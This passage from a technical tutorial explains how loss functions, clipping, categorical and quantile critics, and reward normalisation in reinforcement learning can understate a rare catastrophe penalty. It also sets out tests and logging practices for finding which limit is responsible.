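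DreamerV3's exponentially spaced bins are close together near zero and far apart at the extremes. The 255 bins sit at ±(eᵏ − 1), with k evenly spaced from 0 to 20 in each direction. They are about 0.3 apart near −1 and about 150 apart near −1000. The program averages the bins' values in the original units, weighted by probability. The target for a crash puts about 86% of its probability on the bin near −1021 and the rest on the bin near −872. These average to −1000, so the critic learns the correct value of −10.

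The result depends on whether the critic inverts the compressed values before or after averaging them. Inverting after averaging always understates a rare, large loss, because the compression shrinks the loss before it is averaged. A critic that used DreamerV3's logarithmic scale but inverted after averaging would value the risky action at only −0.07.

With a compressed scale, a large enough penalty can still make the critic rank the safe action higher, but the penalty needed is sometimes too large to use in practice. It must exceed about 1,670 with MuZero's transform and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, with the logarithm.

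When outcomes are certain, both orders give the same answer, so the error may never show up on benchmark tasks with little randomness. A program that borrows one system's bins may use another's decoding rule, so a designer should check the function that turns probabilities into a value. Given a probability of 0.01 on the bin nearest −1000 and 0.99 on the bin at 0, it should return about −10.

Exponentially spaced bins also make the predicted value sensitive to tiny errors in the probabilities of the outermost bins. These bins are at about ±485 million, so mistakenly putting a probability of one in a hundred million on the lowest one lowers the predicted value by about 5. Errors at the two ends partly cancel if the network makes them equally. A designer who knows that no return can fall below −1000 can avoid most of the problem by removing the bins below that.

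### Quantiles

Quantile critics have no preset range of returns. QR-DQN, the best-known example, learns the returns at fixed cumulative probabilities, whereas C51 learns a probability for each of a fixed set of returns. With N quantiles, QR-DQN uses the probabilities 1/(2N), 3/(2N), 5/(2N) and so on, the midpoints of N equal slices of the interval from 0 to 1. An action's value is the average of its quantiles.

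For a quantile at level τ, each outcome above the current estimate moves it up by an amount proportional to τ, and each outcome below moves it down by an amount proportional to 1 − τ, regardless of the size of the error. The estimate settles where a fraction τ of outcomes lies below it. That point has no lower limit, so it can be −1000 or −1,000,000.

In the crash example, quantiles with levels below 0.01 settle at −1000, and those with levels above 0.01 settle at 0. The learned value therefore depends on how many levels are below 0.01.

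| Number of quantiles | Lowest level | Quantiles at −1000 | Value learned (correct: −10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.56% | 0 | 0 |
| 64 | 0.78% | 1 | −15.6 |
| 100 | 0.50% | 1 | −10 |
| 128 | 0.39% | 1 | −7.8 |
| 200 | 0.25% | 2 | −10 |

With 32 quantiles, the critic misses the crash entirely, however large the penalty. With 200, it learns the right value here, but if the chance of a crash were 0.2%, all 200 quantile levels would lie above that probability and the critic would learn 0 instead of −2. A quantile critic can represent an outcome of any size, but it misses outcomes that are too rare. The error in the mean is at most the size of the penalty divided by 2N, where N is the number of quantiles. For 200 quantiles, this is 2.5.

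The low quantiles also take many updates to learn. On average, a quantile at level τ moves towards −1000 by the step size times 0.01 − τ per update. With a step size of 0.001, the lower of the two crash quantiles needs about 130 million updates to reach −1000, and the other needs about 400 million. The ranking becomes correct sooner, after about 20 million updates, once the two have fallen by a total of 200. Because the steps are bounded, a designer can use a larger step size than with squared error, though the estimates then fluctuate more. Chang and colleagues also list the difficulty of estimating tail quantiles as a drawback of avoiding a fixed range. They add that the learned quantiles can cross, so that the estimate for a lower level is above the one for a higher level.

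Most programs train these critics with the quantile Huber loss, which multiplies the Huber loss by τ for outcomes above the estimate and by 1 − τ for outcomes below it. When the error is smaller than the threshold κ, the update shrinks with the error, so a nearly correct estimate stops jumping back and forth. Capping the update for larger errors doesn't reduce the effect of a crash, because the plain quantile update doesn't depend on the size of the error either.

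The smoothing shifts the quantiles slightly. With κ = 1 and 32 quantiles, the lowest settles at −0.64 instead of 0, and the average of all 32 is about −0.045. With 200 quantiles, the average is about −10.03, so the shift is negligible.

As κ increases, the quantile critic learns more of the penalty, but its value continues past the mean. With 32 quantiles, the value is about −0.045κ for κ up to about 600. The ranking becomes correct at κ = 23, well below the 99 that the ordinary Huber loss requires, and the value falls below −10 at about κ = 224. At κ = 1000, the quantile critic learns about −35, while an ordinary Huber critic learns the exact mean. The most reliable choice is therefore a small κ with enough quantiles that several of them lie below the rarest crash probability that matters.

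Truncated quantile critics (TQC), a variant for continuous control, discard the highest quantiles to counter overestimation. This keeps a rare penalty in the value estimate. If a critic with 200 quantiles drops the top 10, the estimated value of the risky action goes from −10 to about −10.5. Dropping the lowest quantiles as outliers would remove the crash from the estimate.

A recent comparison offers little reason to choose a distributional critic for performance alone. In *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small corrections to robot policies that had already learned from demonstrations. On two difficult manipulation tasks, they compared squared error with C51, quantile regression and TQC, using eight runs each. Learning was as fast with squared error as with the others, or faster. Their explanation is that the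 corrections mostly shifted the mean of the critic's values, which squared error targets directly.

SimbaV2 did better with a categorical critic than with squared error, so which works better seems to depend on the agent and the task. Neither comparison included a rare, very large penalty, but they suggest that squared error without a tight cap on updates, which learns −10 in the crash example, is worth considering.

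### Modelling the tail

All the critics so far learn about extreme losses only from the extreme losses in the data. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics used to estimate the size of rare floods, offers a way to extrapolate. Its central result, as *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, concerns the amount x by which a loss exceeds a high threshold. As the threshold rises, the distribution of x approaches the generalised Pareto distribution, in which the probability of an excess of at most x is

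1 − (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of the excess, and the shape ξ sets how heavy the tail is. The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) when ξ is below 1. The variance is infinite when ξ is 0.5 or above. When ξ is 1 or above, the mean is infinite too, so a critic has no correct value to learn.

*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* uses a distributional critic that learns the common returns from samples in the usual way and represents the tail with a generalised Pareto distribution, which has only two parameters.

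A tail model can help when crashes vary in severity. Suppose that 1% of tries lose more than 10, and that the excess over 10 has scale σ = 495 and shape ξ = 0.5. The mean excess is 990, so the average crash loses 1000 and crashes lower the action's value by 10, as in the crash example. But the median crash loses only about 420, while one in a hundred loses more than 8,900. A critic trained on only a handful of crashes will usually underestimate the average loss, because most crashes are milder than average. A fitted tail can allow for worse crashes than any in the data, but its mean depends heavily on the estimated shape. If the fit gave ξ = 0.3 with the same σ, the mean excess would be about 707 instead of 990.

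The crash example has no tail to fit, because every crash has a penalty of exactly 1000. Only the probability of a crash is unknown, and the Pareto formula doesn't help estimate it. A tail fitted to ordinary losses of 1 or 2 also can't reveal a penalty of 1000 that hasn't yet occurred. The theory assumes that moderate and extreme losses follow the same pattern, which is reasonable for floods and market crashes but not for a penalty that a designer assigns to one event.

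The available tests come mostly from finance and concern methods that train the policy to reduce its worst losses. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) uses a fitted tail to estimate the average of the worst total costs. In several simulations, including one of hedging financial options, this method could outperform methods that relied only on the observed costs. Those methods sometimes did quite poorly when extreme observations were scarce. The paper's method estimates gradients by changing the policy's parameters slightly and measuring the effect, so it works only for policies with few parameters.

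*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) tests a version for neural-network policies, again on hedging. On 100,000 simulated market paths, policies trained with and without a tail model had nearly the same average error and similar large errors. On 3,000 paths selected for extreme market outcomes, the policy trained with the tail model had smaller errors across much of the distribution, including the worst cases. This is encouraging for losses that vary continuously, but a critic with a fixed catastrophe penalty would need a separate test.

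### Comparing the options

If the penalty has a known size, the simplest changes are adding an atom at that size or using exponentially spaced bins with the right decoding rule. Both keep fine resolution for ordinary returns. A separate critic that predicts the probability of failure avoids the need to choose a range. Quantiles suit tasks where the worst return is unknown but crashes aren't extremely rare. If losses vary widely in size, tail models are a good fit.

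| Option | Value learned for the risky action (correct: −10) | Price |
|---|---|---|
| C51 with 51 atoms from −1000 to 10 | −10 | Atoms 20 apart; an error of 0.001 in the lowest probability shifts the value by 1 |
| C51's original atoms plus one at −1000 | −10 | Needs a known worst return; same sensitivity to the lowest probability |
| Reward scaling with SimbaV2's formula | −5 if the agent always takes the risk, −0.5 if it does so in 1% of tries | The floor rises as the agent becomes more careful |
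| Range learned with DySEL, targets clipped | About −0.1 or closer to zero if the batch also contains safe actions | Ignores large losses that are rare enough |
| MuZero's transform, averaged before inverting | −0.73 | Understates any rare, large loss |
| Exponentially spaced bins, averaged in original units | −10 | Stray probability on the outermost bins causes large errors |
| 32 quantiles | 0 | Misses any loss with a probability below 1.56% |
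| 200 quantiles | −10 | Misses losses with a probability below 0.25%; learns the low quantiles slowly |
| Tail model | No benefit when every crash costs the same | Needs losses that vary in size and a good estimate of the tail's shape |

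## Finding which limit is hiding the penalty

A designer may not know which limits a program applies, because libraries set many of them by default. Four tests can show whether a limit is active and what kind it is. A few additions to the training log can then identify the specific limit.

### A test with a known answer

The first test trains the critic alone on data from the crash example, such as 10,000 tries of the risky action, exactly 100 of which are crashes, and 10,000 tries of the safe action. The share of crashes stays fixed because no actor is choosing the actions. The loss, optimiser, batch size, range and any reward scaling should match the real program. The critic should learn −10 for the risky action and −1 for the safe one.

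The estimate fluctuates even without any limit. With squared error, a step size of 0.001 and 32 risky tries per batch, its standard deviation is about 0.4, so the designer should average it over about the last 10,000 updates.

Some libraries include similar tests, such as the "probe environments" described in AgileRL's *Debugging Reinforcement Learning*. These are tiny tasks with known values. In the simplest one, the critic evaluates a single state with a value of 1, and a wrong estimate points to a fault in its loss. But a critic with a Huber threshold of 1, a gradient limit of 0.5 and a range of −10 to 10 would pass, because the reward is small and certain. A probe for a catastrophe penalty needs an outcome that is large and rare. A critic that passes with a 1% chance of −1000 may still fail at other settings, so it's worth repeating the test with the real penalty and a rough guess of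 its probability.

### Comparing estimates with returns

The second test uses the real task. For each recorded catastrophe, the designer takes roughly the last 100 steps, computes the discounted return that followed each step, and compares it with the critic's estimate.

TD errors are no substitute for this comparison. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, studied the Bellman error, which is the average TD error for an action in a state. If Δ is the difference between an estimate and the true value, the Bellman error is, apart from its sign,

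Δ(s, a) − γ × (average of Δ(s′, a′))

Errors in the same direction therefore nearly cancel. If every estimate is 100 too high and γ = 0.99, the Bellman error is only 1.

The same problem appeared in simulated locomotion tasks. On slightly noisy data from a humanoid, a critic trained to minimise the Bellman error directly had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.53 and a normalised value error of 0.69. A critic trained towards targets from an older copy of itself, as in DQN, had a mean squared Bellman error of 138 but a normalised value error of only 0.03.

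A floor can go unnoticed for a similar reason. In the earlier example, where a crash is certain and one-step targets are clipped at −10, every estimate settles at a hundredth of its true value, but every TD error computed from the clipped targets is zero.

Comparing single estimates with single returns is fair only where the crash was already unavoidable. In the crash example, every recorded crash has a return of −1000, although the correct estimate just before it is −10. Where the outcome is still uncertain, the designer has to average the returns from all similar situations, including those that ended safely. The returns should also come from the policy that the critic evaluates. A Q-learning critic estimates the return when the best actions follow, so episodes with random exploration can have lower returns than an accurate estimate.

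Stable-Baselines3's *Logger* lists explained variance, which compares the critic's predictions with returns and is 1 when they match exactly. It is of little use when crashes are rare. If half the tries in the crash example are risky, a critic that predicts the expected return perfectly scores only 0.004, because chance accounts for nearly all the variance in returns. A critic trained with the Huber loss and κ = 1 scores −0.001.

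### Changing the penalty, then training longer

The third test repeats the first with a penalty of −100 and then −1000, which moves the correct value of the risky action from −1 to −10. If the learned value doesn't move, a limit is binding at both penalties. A limit can also bind only at the larger penalty. For example, if targets are clipped at −200, the learned value moves only from −1 to −2.

The designer has to compare values in the original reward units. If the program divides rewards by their standard deviation, increasing the penalty tenfold also increases the divisor tenfold, so a correct critic still outputs about −0.1. According to the documentation of Gymnasium, a library of training environments, its reward scaling also depends on past trajectories and is wrong just after a restart. If the program saves the divisor with each estimate, the designer can convert the estimates back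 to the original units.

The fourth test is to train for much longer, perhaps ten times as many updates. If the estimate keeps falling, that suggests a limit on speed. If it has settled above −10, that suggests a biased fixed point or a floor. To confirm that it has settled, the designer can start a second run from −20. If both runs end at the same wrong value, more training won't help. With κ = 1 and a step size of 0.001, the second run takes about 20,000 updates to rise close to zero.

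Making the crash certain then shows whether a floor is limiting the estimate or capped updates are biasing the value it settles at. A floor would still stop the estimate short of −1000, whereas capped updates would let it get there.

| Cause | Value with a 1% chance of −100 (correct: −1) | Value with a 1% chance of −1000 (correct: −10) | Estimate if −1000 is certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber loss, κ = 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | Falls steadily to −1000 |
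| Gradient limit of 0.5, batches of 64 | −0.45 | −0.45 | Falls steadily to −1000 |
| Targets clipped at −10, or C51 from −10 to 10 | −0.1 | −0.1 | Stops at −10 |
| Output bounded at −5 | −1 | −5 | Stops at −5 |
| Error clipped inside the loss | 0 | 0 | Stays at 0 |
| 32 quantiles | 0 | 0 | Falls steadily to −1000 |
| Rewards clipped at −1 | −0.01 | −0.01 | Stops at −1 |

### What to log

Averages over all the training data can hide what happens to rare crashes. Microsoft (2026) reports that, in training language-model agents that use tools, average loss and reward could stay stable while rare catastrophic behaviour became more common. Its engineers therefore tracked percentiles and separated the data by type of interaction. For a critic, the useful split is between data with a catastrophe and data without one.

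Each kind of limit needs its own measurement:

- For the Huber loss, log the share of errors larger than κ. In the crash example with κ = 1, this is only 1% of the risky tries, which looks harmless, but it is 100% of the crashes.
- For gradient clipping, log the norm before clipping and the share of batches that the program clips. With a limit of 0.5 and batches of 64, that share is 47%, and every clipped batch contains a crash.
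- For a bounded output, log the distance between the estimate and its bound in the states just before a catastrophe. For clipped targets, log the average amount that clipping removes. With a floor of −10, this is 9.9 for the risky action, exactly the error in its learned value.
- For a categorical critic, log the probability on the lowest atom. This is 1% for the risky action if V_min is −10, but also if V_min is −1000, where C51 loses nothing. The log should therefore include how far the targets fall below V_min before projection.

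Few of these numbers are logged by default. The DQN code in Stable-Baselines3 (*Source code for stable_baselines3.dqn.dqn*) logs the loss, the number of updates and the exploration rate. It clips gradients with a PyTorch function that returns their total norm (*torch.nn.utils.clip grad norm*), but it discards the result, so logging the norm takes only a small change.

Logged values can also be easy to misread. In Stable-Baselines3, "clip_fraction" describes clipping in PPO's policy loss, not gradient clipping. The usual logging command, "record", keeps only the last value before each printout. With the default settings, the displayed DQN loss therefore comes from a single batch of 32, which often contains no crash. The "record_mean" command suits rare events better because it averages all the values since the last printout.

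Other libraries log different quantities. RLinf's *Training Metrics* lists the actor's gradient norm and the fraction of clipped value updates. The C51 program in CleanRL, a collection of short reference programs, logs the cross-entropy loss and the Q-values, but neither gives the probability on the lowest atom.

The documentation also lists the limits themselves, which differ between programs for the same algorithm. Stable-Baselines3's DQN uses smooth L1 loss with a threshold of 1, while CleanRL's Atari DQN uses squared error. Tianshou's C51 has a default range of −10 to 10, while TensorFlow's C51 tutorial requires the user to supply both ends of the range. CleanRL used a range of −100 to 100 for one C51 run on Acrobot, a small control task. In the crash example, that range would give the two actions equal values.

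### A critic with three limits

Suppose a designer starts with the DQN implementation from Stable-Baselines3, which by default uses a smooth L1 threshold of 1, batches of 32 and a gradient limit of 10. The designer then adds code from another project that clips the targets at −50. If the critic has one weight and is trained with plain gradient steps on only risky tries, it learns a value of −0.01.

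A designer who removes one limit at a time, restoring each before removing the next, could wrongly conclude that the target clip and the gradient limit are both harmless. Removing only the target clip leaves the value at −0.01, because smooth L1 gives a target of −1000 no more influence than one of −50. Removing only the gradient limit also changes nothing, because smooth L1 already keeps the gradient below 10.

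It is better to remove the limits in the order they affect the penalty, and to leave each one off while testing the next.

| Change, added to those above | Value learned (correct: −10) |
|---|---|
| None | −0.01 |
| Remove the target clip | −0.01 |
| Replace smooth L1 with squared error | −3.8 |
| Remove the gradient limit | −10 |

The value of −3.8 comes from the gradient limit, which had no effect until the loss changed. About 27.5% of batches contain a crash, and the program cuts the gradient of each one to 10, so learning settles where

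0.725 × q + 0.275 × 10 = 0

PyTorch's built-in squared error omits the factor of ½, which doubles the gradient before clipping. With that version, the critic would settle at −1.9.

The designer can find the first two limits before any training by running the gradient check on a single crash transition. The same check also exposes an error clipped inside the loss. With a starting estimate of 0, the reward would be the full −1000, but the target would be −50 and the gradient would be 1 instead of 1000. Rereading the code line by line, which is how OpenAI found most of the bugs in its own DQN project, would also turn up a forgotten target clip.

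Once the critic has learned −10, the designer can restore the limits with better settings. After removing the target clip, the designer only needs to raise the smooth L1 threshold to 1000. Smooth L1 divides its gradient by the threshold, so the gradient of this one-weight critic never exceeds 1 and the gradient limit of 10 has no effect. The program's default optimiser, Adam, largely cancels the change in scale, so learning doesn't become 1000 times slower.

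### Failures that look like a limit

If the critic passes the first test but still undervalues catastrophes in the real task, the data may contain too few of them. *Trial without Error* (2017) trained agents on Atari games while a person, and later a program that imitated the person, blocked catastrophic actions. In Pong, about one observation in 166 was catastrophic at first, but only about one in 100,000 was once the agent had learned to avoid these actions. At that rate, a replay buffer of a million transitions holds about ten catastrophes, and only about one in 3,000 batches of 32 transitions contains one.

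A low training loss doesn't rule out such a shortage. If the data include the step into a skid but not the crash that follows, they don't determine the skid's value. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when relevant transitions are missing, infinitely many wrong solutions can have zero Bellman error on the remaining data.

The designer can check whether the data contains too few crashes by adding copies of the recorded ones. In the crash example, if crashes make up 5% of the risky tries instead of 1%, the estimate of a critic with no limit should fall to −50. With the Huber loss and κ = 1, it would fall only to about −0.05.

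A critic can also learn the penalty and then forget it. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues point out that a large penalty stops discouraging a DQN agent once the replay buffer no longer contains any catastrophes. Keeping all past data doesn't fully solve this, because catastrophes become a tiny fraction of the data. Their method keeps the states that led to catastrophes in a separate buffer.

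To detect forgetting, the designer can save some catastrophe transitions and track the critic's estimates for them throughout training. If the critic forgets, the estimates fall and later rise. With the Huber loss, prioritised replay can produce the same pattern as its sampling correction increases, so the designer should hold that correction fixed before concluding that the critic forgets.

*Trial without Error* used a different test, setting the learning rate to zero. While training continued, the Pong agent attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode when it sampled actions from its policy, and 0.079 when it always took the most probable action. With training frozen, the rates fell to 0.003 and 0. This strongly suggests that the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes and that further updates kept undoing what it had learned. During training, the probability of a catastrophic action varied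 between one in a billion and three in ten, so the designer should freeze copies from several points in training.

Finally, the program may clip the rewards before they reach the critic. PyTorch's *Things to consider when debugging RL* recommends keeping rewards between −1 and 1. If the designer does this by clipping, the critic learns −0.01 for the risky action, almost exactly what it would learn with the Huber loss and κ = 1. The designer can tell the two apart by making the crash certain, because the estimate then stops at −1 only if the rewards are clipped.

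A normalisation tool may be clipping the reward. Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* has a setting that limits the size of rewards, and it normalises rewards by default. Tianshou's *Extend and fix reward/return normalizations* (2023), a proposed change to the library, reported that one normaliser had a fixed limit of 10, which users couldn't adjust and probably didn't know about. The designer should check the reward of a crash in a batch drawn for training, rather than the reward stored in the replay buffer. In Stable-Baselines3, DQN normalises rewards as it draws each batch, so a crash stored as −1000 can reach the critic as a much smaller penalty.
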